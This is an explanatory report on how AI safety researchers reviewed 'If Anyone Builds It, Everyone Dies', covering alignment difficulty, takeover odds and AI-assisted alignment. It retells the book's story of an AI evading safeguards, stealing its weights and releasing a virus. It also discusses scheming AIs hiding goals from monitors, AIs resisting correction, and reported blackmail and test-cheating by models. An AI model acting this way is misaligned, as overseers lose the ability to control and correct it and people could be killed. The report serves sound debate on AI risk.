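# How AI safety researchers received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

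## The book, its reviewers and three ways to disagree with it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book for general readers on the danger of superintelligent AI, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025, and Bodley Head is the British publisher. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds an AI more capable than all of humanity with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They want governments to ban such an AI by treaty.

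Some of the most critical reviews came from people who also fear that AI could take over the world, and several of them work on preventing it. MIRI staff and their allies replied, sometimes within days.

### The thesis and the three parts

In this report, superintelligence means an AI that outperforms individual humans and humanity as a whole at nearly every mental task. This follows the book's definition, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. No existing system comes close to meeting it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree about what it means. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, has a similar definition but explicitly includes economic, scientific and military capacities.

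Two more terms recur in the dispute. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want, including in situations its training did not cover. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not everyone dies.

The book's thesis is that if anyone in the world builds a superintelligence with methods even loosely resembling today's, and with an understanding of AI not much better than today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The title, read literally, drops the qualifications about techniques and understanding, and some reviewers who could accept the qualified claim objected strongly to the unqualified one.

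Part one makes the book's argument, starting with how large language models are built. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts them over months using trillions of words of text. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out that behaviour by reading them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the limited sense in which a chess program wants to win. The program defends its queen and lays traps because that behaviour wins games.

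Reviewers disagreed most about the next step in the argument, which is that a system's goals will differ from the ones its trainers intended. The main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced creatures who crave ice cream and invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with comparably odd goals would have no particular reason to keep people alive. In a conflict, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat a cavalry regiment from 1825. In their account, people die because the machine has other uses for the planet, not because it is malicious.

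Part two, chapters seven to nine, tells a story in which a company finds a way to run an AI called Sable at a vastly larger parallel scale, and Sable starts plotting against it. Sable reasons in its own language, which the company's staff barely understand. It gets past the safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It then gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but later causes hundreds of rare cancers, and humanity turns to AI for cures. Sable improves itself into a full superintelligence only after this, then invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one way that events could go and do not predict the details. Critics still had good reason to examine it, because a story chosen to make a takeover vivid also reveals their assumptions.

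Part three covers remedies, but it opens with comparisons meant to show why alignment is hard. Engineers cannot repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and a computer system has to withstand an attacker who looks for its one flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares compare current alignment research to alchemy. They propose a shutdown treaty, an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It would rely on compute monitoring, which means tracking advanced AI chips and their uses. Kraus places the book in a line that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and thinks its drastic remedy sets it apart.

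The book covers all of that in 233 pages, excluding references. Chapters open with a parable and close with a code that links to a much longer online supplement, which makes it hard to say whether the book leaves a question unanswered. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, looked in the supplement for missing steps. She usually found them, but pointed out that very few readers would look there.

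The book sold well at first. Mowshowitz (2025), a newsletter writer who had reviewed it very favourably, reported in his roundup *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth place in nonfiction on Apple Books and second in the United Kingdom. Readers were rating it 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Early ratings come mostly from people who sought a book out, so they are weak evidence about the wider public.

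### How MIRI came to write for the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025). He soon came to see the risks as more pressing and reversed the organisation's aim. For most of the next two decades its staff did technical research, much of it mathematics about how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director the year after and is now president.

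By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected that research to arrive in time. On 1 April he posted an essay, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard to, and that survival was "unattainable". He measured dignity by how much a person's efforts improved humanity's odds, however poor the odds were, so he was not telling anyone to stop work.

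A year later Yudkowsky took the case to a general audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky answered in TIME that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI made its change of direction official, putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

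The book is part of that effort, and its bluntness is deliberate. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," Yudkowsky told the news site Semafor in an interview published four days before the release (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). He acknowledged that some readers might be put off, but said somebody had to describe what was happening and then see how the world responded.

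### The reviewers

Some reviewers were put off by the book. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college" as they tried mushrooms for the first time. Albergotti found the catastrophe possible but very unlikely. Reviewers like these doubted the danger itself and had little in common with the critics inside the field.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, is a good example of a critic from inside the field. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he wrote that he thought the first two parts were the best available introduction to the risk for a general reader, and the third was somewhere between okay and awful. He rejected the thesis but still recommended the book. Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, also takes superintelligence seriously, but she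 advised newcomers to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which she thought at least contained the real argument. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, thought Yudkowsky and Soares argued the core case decently but obscured it with smug prose.

So a reviewer's opinion of the argument is a poor guide to whether they recommended the book or what policy they supported. Piper agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares said and found the rest unproven, but she still concluded that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence.

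Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the book early. An audio version of his review, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), came out on 12 September. The philosopher William MacAskill posted a short and mostly negative review on Twitter, though he praised Yudkowsky and Soares for stating plainly what they believe. Some replies came from MIRI. Max Harms (2025) argued against Collier's review, which he called disappointing, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Rob Bensinger answered MacAskill, and Aaron Scher wrote a long comment under Shlegeris's post.

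| Person | Role at the time | Date (2025) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | Blogger, Astral Codex Ten | By 12 September | Recommends it to general readers; less certain of the main premise |
| Shlegeris | Chief executive, Redwood Research | 17 September | Recommends it; rejects the thesis and the programme |
| Shakeel Hashim | Editor, Transformer | By 17 September | A much-needed warning, badly written |
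| Collier | Editor, Asterisk | September | Incoherent, and little changed since 2008 |
| Kelsey Piper | Journalist, The Argument | September | Very important and very frustrating |
| William MacAskill | Philosopher, Forethought (research nonprofit) | September | Poor arguments; the treaty distracts from better work |
| Kraus | Tarbell Fellow (journalism), writing in Lawfare | 5 December | Thesis unproven, but even a small risk is arguably too high |
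| Rob Bensinger | Communications, MIRI | September | Ranks Collier's review among the lowest in quality |
| Harms | Alignment researcher, MIRI | September | Collier mistakes a sudden jump in AI ability for a premise of the case |
| Aaron Scher | Technical governance researcher, MIRI | September | The alchemy comparison is right, and justifies a moratorium by itself |

The table leaves out much of the agreement with the book. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of it and thought its conclusions would hold even where he disputed the reasoning.

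Several of the critics expect a gradual transition to superintelligence through many intermediate systems, rather than the one sudden jump that others fear. They think those systems could make AI-assisted alignment possible, in which AIs weaker than superintelligence do the research that would make stronger ones safe. How much of that research a company could do depends partly on its lead time, meaning how long it could pause for safety work before a rival overtook it. In the meantime, these critics favour incremental measures such as safety research, transparency rules and evaluations, each of which lowers the risk somewhat without halting development. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that such measures will barely change the outcome.

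### Three tests

Critics of the book made several complaints at once, and a reply to one often left the rest unanswered. It helps to separate disputes over substance, tone and strategic fit. Disputes over substance are about whether the book's claims are true, and they would continue if the book were rewritten in another tone. Disputes over tone are about how Yudkowsky and Soares express the claims, and such a rewrite would end them. Disputes over strategic fit are about how advocating the claims affects other safety work, and they would continue even between people who agreed on both the claims and the tone.

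Take an invented review, three sentences long:

The book never shows that the weaker AIs we build first won't help enough in making later ones safe. It treats the people working on this approach as fools. And a minister who hears that only a worldwide ban will work may well drop the audit bill she was about to pass.

The first complaint is about substance. If a tactful editor reworded the book but kept every claim, the argument would still be missing.

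The second complaint is harder to classify. If an editor cut the contempt but kept the judgement that this research will fail, and the reviewer still objected, then his complaint is about the judgement, and the contempt only made it more hurtful. If he were satisfied, it is about tone. Collier's remark that Yudkowsky implies the rest of the field are idiots is ambiguous in the same way.

The third complaint concerns strategic fit. Two readers could accept the book's thesis and like its prose, yet disagree about how its loud demand for a ban would affect the audit bill. One worries that it would hurt the bill, while the other expects it to make the bill look moderate and help it pass. Rewriting the book would not settle their disagreement.

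When we apply the tests to real reviews, the editor has to keep every probability as well as every claim. Changing "everyone will die" to "everyone will probably die" changes what the sentence asserts, even though it may seem only to soften the tone. A reviewer who calls the book overconfident is therefore usually disagreeing with its substance.

The other caution is that disagreements about strategic fit are the easiest of the three to misdiagnose. Mowshowitz discusses a blogger who liked the first two parts of the book and urged Yudkowsky and Soares to ask only for what politicians would currently consider. He replies that this advice makes sense only if the politically acceptable measures would substantially improve the odds, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they would not. If the invented reviewer expects the audit bill to prevent a good share of disasters and MIRI expects it to prevent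 almost none, they still disagree about what is true, even though they seem to be arguing about tactics.

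## Whether the argument supports near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares make much of their case through parables, so reviewers had to work out the premises for themselves. A compact version has three:

1. Developers grow AIs through training and do not design them. Nobody can read an AI's goals off its weights or write chosen goals into them.
2. Training does not fix what an AI comes to want. A superintelligence produced by current methods would have goals that its makers never intended, and its ideal world would have no use for people.
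3. A superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity, and everyone would die.

If all three premises are true, the qualified claim about superintelligence built with methods like today's is also true. The premises do not establish that anyone will build one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that someone will, and Kraus lists their reasons: companies openly aim for it and stand to profit, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines below the human level. *The Problem* adds that in board games, AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. However, the argument does not require an AI that rapidly improves itself, as Harms stressed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*.

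Critics disagree about which premise is weak. Stephen McAleese (2026), in *IABIED Book Review*, contested only the premise that alignment is difficult, and doubted that there are good counterarguments to the others. Shlegeris and Hashim also have doubts about the third premise.

### The title and its condition

Shlegeris is fairly sympathetic to the qualified claim, but in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he complains that the book repeatedly shifts from it to the unqualified claim in its title. That step requires an extra premise, and he sees two candidates.

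The first is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AIs won't have changed the world much by then. Shlegeris made this argument around 2020. When he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he believed, perhaps wrongly, that they were making it too. He no longer reads them that way, because they decline to say when superintelligence will come.

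The second candidate for the extra premise is that the outcome would be the same even if decades passed before superintelligence arrived, powerful AIs had been around for a while by then, and researchers had far more practice at getting AIs to behave. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are confident of this, but that the book contains almost nothing to support it. He rejects it because he expects the years before superintelligence to offer many chances to reduce the risk.

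*The title is reasonable*, an online essay defending the book, replies that the thesis always included this condition. "It" means an AI able to defeat humanity, grown through opaque training and built with roughly the understanding people have now. If interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AIs, advanced until developers could predict how their next model would behave, that model would fall outside the thesis. Someone who expects this progress therefore does not contradict the book. The essay admits that the book is slightly unclear about which techniques count as current.

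The book's online supplement also says that the title does not express complete certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend lifting a vial of poison, when nobody would mention the possibility of a miracle cure.

These replies show that the title isn't dishonest, but on their reading it no longer predicts what will happen. A reader might give the qualified claim 95% and think there is a 30% chance that anyone will build superintelligence under those conditions (both numbers are invented). Her probability of extinction by this route would then be 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. She would agree with the thesis almost completely and still expect humanity to survive. The essay accepts something close to this when it treats "therefore, shut it down" as a second thesis, which readers can dispute separately.

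Shlegeris has reservations about the qualified claim too. He thinks the arguments are much stronger for an AI of unlimited intelligence than for one that is barely superintelligent. He would sign a weaker statement that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that every reason for hope is flawed, and that many of those reasons require all companies with dangerous models to act competently. He thinks developers should have to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so.

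### What evolution says about AI goals

The second premise relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. In the book, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, so humans will care about nothing else. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that used to go along with reproduction. People who understand what evolution selected for still use contraception and artificial sweeteners.

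The book's AI counterpart is Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Just as humans invented sucralose as a substitute for sugar, a more powerful Mink might find a substitute for delighted users, perhaps strings of gibberish that satisfy it better than any human conversation. Nobody could have guessed the details from its training.

McAleese describes an experiment that the book leaves out. In 2022 researchers trained an AI on CoinRun, a video game, and rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go to the end". A simple fix is to put the coin in random places during training, which helps the AI learn the right goal. McAleese worries that a capable AI with a wrong goal would resist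 this kind of correction, because its retrained version would no longer pursue that goal.

MacAskill granted that the evolution analogy gives lay readers the gist of training, but he thought it gives little evidence of how hard alignment is. He argued that developers are trying to make AI keep its intended goals in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution was not a process aimed at producing creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings. Developers also have tools that evolution lacked. They can test an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and shape an individual mind in detail as it learns. Interpretability lets them partly see how it works inside. They can also train against a general desire for power, which evolution rewarded.

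The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had attacked a shortened argument. He reads the analogy as showing only that the link between training and preferences is complicated, which would justify no more than keeping fools away from the problem. The book reaches its stronger conclusion by adding that some complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. On this reading, MacAskill's tools respond to these further premises, but Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of current models shows that the tools do not work well yet.

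Gillen's version of the argument is better, but it depends entirely on whether developers can find and fix what goes wrong. Gillen himself says the chapter does not support the claim that fixing is hard. A critic in the same discussion complained that the book never works through what happens when developers examine their results and make adjustments.

Another participant gave a reason to distrust testing. Human tastes diverged from what aids reproduction when people gained an enormous range of new options, and the participant argued that an AI would go through a similar change once it could take over. Developers cannot test for this beforehand, because a real opportunity to take over would be too dangerous and a clever AI would recognise a fake one. This seems to me the hardest point for MacAskill to answer, although it assumes that good behaviour in ordinary situations carries over poorly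 to one where the AI could take over.

Harms conceded more than Gillen did. He agreed that the evolution analogy has limited value and that developers, unlike evolution, are aiming at a result. He differed from MacAskill mainly in expecting people to be less competent. He may well be right, but evolution provides no evidence for this judgement about companies and governments.

Bensinger made a different correction in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He wrote that MIRI thinks current safety work is insufficient for superintelligence, not irrelevant to it. MacAskill answered that the main question was still how anyone could be so confident that the work would fall short even with extra time and help from much more capable AIs.

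The most thorough attack on the analogy is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. For example, someone raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

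McAleese still sees some resemblance to evolution. In a common method of training chatbots, developers build a reward model from people's preferences between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model shapes the chatbot from outside, much as inherited drives shape what a person learns. The resemblance is only partial, because the second step adjusts the chatbot's own weights.

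### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

MacAskill objects that even if the evolution argument succeeds and AIs end up with goals nobody intended, Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that those AIs would be catastrophically misaligned, meaning that they would try to disempower humanity if they had the chance. An AI is imperfectly aligned if it does not always try to do what its developers wanted. A chatbot that flatters its users already fits that description, but it is not planning to take power.

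Other critics describe the gap in terms of how training carries over to new situations. They argue that an AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some situations its training did not cover, but these need not include situations where a takeover is possible, and the strange behaviour need not be a grab for power. An image classifier may mistake a doctored photograph of a gorilla for a school bus, but this is little evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs.

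The distinction also bears on why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. They predict that an AI's goals will be lethal even though they call those goals unpredictable. McAleese explains the reasoning with a lottery, where you can't predict the winning number but can be confident that your ticket will lose. If acceptable goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals and training does not reliably select for them, an AI will probably end up with unacceptable goals, even if no one can predict which ones.

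But the lottery comparison works only if few possible AIs would let humanity survive. Very few would if survival requires an AI that shares human values exactly, but many more might if it is enough for the AI to follow instructions within limits and let people correct it.

Training does not choose at random among possible outcomes. McAleese reports an argument from curve fitting. Infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through any finite set of data points, and almost all of them predict the next point badly. By the same reasoning, large neural networks should fail on new data. They usually succeed, because training favours some solutions over others. McAleese is unsure how far this applies to goals, but it shows that counting the possible outcomes is a poor way to predict what training will produce.

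Defenders reply that imperfect alignment would not stay harmless as AIs improved. *The title is reasonable* argues that an AI cannot do months of original research without setting goals of its own and finding ways around obstacles. Such an AI would achieve those goals better if it did not have to obey anyone. Developers could install safeguards to counteract that incentive, but the safeguards would have to be stronger the smarter the AI became.

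MIRI once ran workshops on how to build an AI that lets people fix their mistakes. Mathematicians took part, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. The essay argues that the book should have mentioned this work to show readers where the confidence comes from.

I think the reply plausibly describes a pressure that developers would have to resist, but it does not show that they would fail. They would fail only if the pressure overcame every safeguard, including ones that nobody has yet invented.

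### The demand for evidence

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the book offers almost no evidence from real AIs. In the chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words of alien dialogue and more than 1,400 about Mink and its makers, but found effectively no research. They want the theory to make testable predictions about weaker systems, and do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence. Nina Panickssery, another sceptical reviewer, also objected to the lack of evidence.

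The online supplement comes closer to doing this. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human failings, so an antisemitic chatbot, for example, is better evidence of human drives than of alien ones.

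A reader of their essay answered that human drives would be no safer, because a selfish human with superhuman abilities could also bring disaster. That seems right, so the objection doesn't refute premise two, which requires AIs to want something their makers did not intend. A human vice would meet that requirement. But if AIs take their motives from human writing, there is less reason to expect, as the book does, that their ideal world would have no people in it.

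Good behaviour by AIs is harder to interpret. Barnett and colleagues observed in November 2025 that millions of people used AIs every day, in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. The supplement answers that companies train their models to sound friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence about motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

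The cookie comparison is a little unfair, because nobody trained the coworker over and over until he seemed nice. Because misbehaviour happens despite the training, it also shows that the training failed in that case. It does not identify the motive, so neither the supplement's six examples nor a polite chatbot can settle whether AIs have alien drives.

Another commenter defended the book by arguing that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so logic is the only way to study them in advance. This is a good reason to take the argument seriously before the evidence arrives, but it doesn't justify near-certainty, because pleasant behaviour now does not support a theory that predicts both that behaviour and a later disaster.

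The book's comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security have the same limitation. The supplement acknowledges that some analogies make alignment look easier, then lists ways superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus notes that this is just another analogy and offers a rival one, in which the precursors of superintelligence so far are mostly fairly harmless chat assistants, whereas nuclear weapons evolved from lethal explosives. McAleese reports a more technical doubt. A rocket with a fin where its fuel tank should be fails at once, but engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance.

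McAleese felt confident that the book's case was true after writing it out, but became much less sure once he had written out the counterarguments. He still finds the book somewhat more convincing than its critics, though he is hesitant about this.

### Whether a misaligned superintelligence would win

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The alignment question concerns the first two premises. The question about the period before superhuman AI falls outside all three premises, and what happens in that period determines whether the condition in the qualified claim will still hold when someone builds superintelligence.

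Kraus's doubts about an AI victory start from the book's story, in which the AI Sable gets past one obstacle after another. He thinks people could strengthen each one. Researchers could treat it as a warning when a model starts thinking in a language they cannot follow. AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could check an AI's memories, messages and outputs for signs of malice. Even an AI that got past these defenses might find it hard to invent self-replicating factories, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

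The AI might also face billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that people could not keep those AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. This answer makes the third premise depend on the second, because it fails if developers can align the other AIs tolerably well.

Even an AI that took over might not kill everyone. Hashim complained in Transformer that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot explain why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might suit us better. Shlegeris added that an AI barely strong enough to take over might have to kill people it would rather spare, while an overwhelmingly strong one could leave them alone.

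A slightly kind AI might spare humanity if it gave up little by doing so. *The title is reasonable*, an essay defending the argument, disputes that the sacrifice would be small. It argues that an AI that held back from boiling the oceans would expand more slowly and lose many galaxies' worth of resources, so it would have to care about people quite a lot to spare them. The essay gives no more than a 9% chance that an AI's kindness would prevent an extremely bad outcome. The book itself points out that people keep dogs, not wolves, and suggests that an AI might likewise turn humans into something else before keeping them as pets.

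These are stronger reasons to expect a terrible result from a takeover than to accept the thesis that literally everyone would die.

### The numbers

Reviewers gave widely different probabilities, partly because they were estimating different things. On a podcast, MacAskill gave 1–10% for existential risk from AI, which covers permanent disasters as well as extinction, and warned that the figure depends on exactly what one means. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction. Alexander gave a figure below 25% and guessed that MIRI's would be 95–99%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

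| Whose estimate | Probability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Human extinction from AI |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential risk from AI, including outcomes short of extinction |
| MacAskill | 1–40% | AI takeover; an example of a risk he would call high but not extreme |
| Alexander | Under 25% | Disaster from AI |
| Alexander, guessing for MIRI | 95–99% | The same risk as he thinks MIRI sees it |
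| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | One named person's death at the hands of AI |

MacAskill's figures are for what will happen overall, after allowing for everything people might do first. He also rejects the arguments for the qualified claim, although someone with the same figures could give that claim a high probability, as in the invented case of 95% and 30%.

Bentham's Bulldog divided the path to extinction into five stages, estimated the chance of disaster at each, and multiplied the estimates. Five stages at about 48% each would give 2.6%. One of his critics objected that multiplying many probabilities almost automatically produces a small number. Five stages at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% give about a third. Yudkowsky had named this the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years earlier.

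Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier stages have gone badly, which people tend to forget. If both ordinary training and dedicated research have failed to align an AI, the problem is probably harder than anyone thought, so the later stages are more likely to go badly too. But the calculation is also difficult for MIRI, because reaching 95% over the same five stages would require an average of 99% per stage.

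### How sure the book asks readers to be

Some defenders think these criticisms miss the book's purpose. They say it argues for its thesis, not that readers should be more than 90% confident in it. One defender, who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, wrote that a non-expert who finished the book equally pessimistic would be making an error, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident.

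Arguing for a claim is different from arguing that readers should be nearly certain of it. A historian, for example, can argue that a king was murdered without arguing that readers should be 95% sure. A reviewer who finishes the book thinking its claim is 20% likely to be true has not thereby found a mistake in it. If he started out thinking the claim very improbable, saying so would describe his position better than counting the lack of proof against it.

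Yudkowsky and Soares make claims about likelihood. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and in their supplement they call superintelligent AI "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone than to keep people alive. Critics can fairly ask what supports these claims.

Bensinger made a more modest argument against MacAskill, that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything the optimists count on will hold, which would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied, in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book does not argue for a 10% chance and that he had not been arguing against one. Shlegeris made the same point to Bensinger. He said MIRI could have centred the book on the weaker claims but chose the much stronger one, so it was fair for reviewers to respond to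 that.

The defender who warned against extreme confidence attributed MIRI's pessimism to many years of looking for solutions without finding any. Readers of a short popular book cannot examine that experience, and the strength of a failed search as evidence depends on how thorough it was. *The title is reasonable* quotes the supplement as saying that humanity has worked far less hard on correctable AI than on string theory. The workshops' failure is therefore decent evidence that nobody has a solution now, but much weaker evidence that nobody will find one.

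The supplement also cites a longer record, saying that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress towards understanding intelligence well enough to craft it. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to adopt a broader framework, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers, but still sound as if they were reasoning within MIRI's older one. Even taken at face value, the record mainly supports the qualified claim, which is about AI built with roughly today's understanding. Extinction is nearly certain only if that understanding stays inadequate until somebody builds superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know how long that will be.

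## Whether earlier AI systems could help make superintelligence safe

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris argues that the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to lower the risk, and that most safety effort should go into using them. He expects researchers by then to be used to seeing AIs do unintended things with noticeably bad results.

AI-assisted alignment is the most ambitious way to use those years. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss it quickly, arguing that an AI is either too weak to do more than help a little with interpretability or already too smart and dangerous to trust. Shlegeris objects that this does not answer the most thoughtful versions of the plan, though he concedes that hardly anyone had published one. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt was still writing one up when the book came out.

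### A chain of successors

MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence, because earlier AIs will help them. In the plan as he describes it, humans first have to align, or at least control, an AI slightly below human level. They and that AI then do the same for a human-level one, all of them work on the next, and so on.

Suppose a company has an AI called A that does research almost as well as its best staff. The staff test A, restrict its access and check its work until they can rely on it for narrow tasks. They then set ten thousand copies of A to work on the next model, B. The copies run experiments, invent tests that B might fail and examine its internals for signs of deceit. Once the staff are satisfied with B, it helps with the model after that, C, so no human has to understand C unaided.

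MacAskill calls this period crucial because it could supply vast amounts of AI labour and because researchers would have a much clearer idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

The staff do not have to trust A completely. Redwood Research works on what it calls AI control, which means monitoring and restricting an AI to get useful work out of it even though it may be plotting against its users. Control gets harder as AIs get smarter, so eventually people would have to hand the safety work over to AIs they trust. One commenter under Shlegeris's review wanted to hand it over to roughly the weakest AIs that clearly outdo humans, including at conceptually difficult work, because handing it over to much stronger AIs seemed more dangerous.

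The plan could fail if A has goals that nobody noticed, because A would then be a poor inspector for B, and each generation could pass its faults to the next. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger drew on a conversation with someone at MIRI to argue that an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its own messy goals conflict with human flourishing probably isn't smart enough to do alignment research either. If companies race ahead, he expects humans and AIs that aren't superhuman to make "basically" no progress on alignment. He says researchers today mostly find patches for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Developing a real understanding of how intelligence works would take a lot of intelligence, and he thinks people assisted by weak AIs would mislead themselves instead.

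I don't think this rules out as much as Bensinger suggests. An AI might notice that it has odd goals and still do honest work, because its overseers check the results or because it has little to gain by cheating. But although overseers can check an experiment by repeating it, they would find it much harder to judge a theory of how an AI's goals change as it becomes smarter. Bensinger thinks the problem calls for that sort of theory.

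Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, has a looser version of the plan. He expects a long series of models from several companies, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. He also expects society to grow stronger as people use the models to defend themselves and to study how to control AI. If alignment is going badly, he expects to see increasingly large failures well before one could kill everyone. He does not take a good outcome for granted, and wrote that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

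### When failure becomes fatal

MIRI gives MacAskill and Barak the same answer. The book divides AI development into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Researchers can learn from their failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

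The book's comparison with space probes relies on a milder form of this problem. Steven Adler explains in his review that tests only approximate the conditions a spacecraft will meet in the atmosphere of Mars, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its builders did not anticipate those conditions perfectly.

Bensinger argues that gradual progress doesn't close the gap. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. At some point a coup still goes from hopeless to feasible, and the general's good behaviour while he was weak is little evidence of what he will do then. Reading the general's mind would help, but not enough. The ruler might catch him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet and train him out of the habit, but the training would still have to hold once a coup could succeed.

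The book's online supplement has a similar example about Bob, a co-worker whom someone is considering making dictator of a country. That person could try Bob out as mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up. Barak answered that AI development will involve many generations of Bobs. One starts as an intern, later ones manage teams of other Bobs, and eventually a Bob might be the real mayor of a town and then run a province. The feared outcome could arrive without warning only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other tasks, which Barak finds highly unlikely.

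His argument depends on misaligned AIs being clumsy before they are dangerous. Greenblatt, whose own plan also relies on help from AIs, described how that could fail if AIs scheme, meaning that they hide their real goals from people. Schemers might be able to reliably avoid detection at a level of ability far below the one needed to take over. Researchers could then study only schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. The schemers they catch may also differ in important ways from those that hide well. Near the first level, researchers could not easily tell whether a fix had stopped the scheming or just improved the hiding.

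Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He thinks people will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but that it could easily go badly, especially if fast AI progress forces them to rush.

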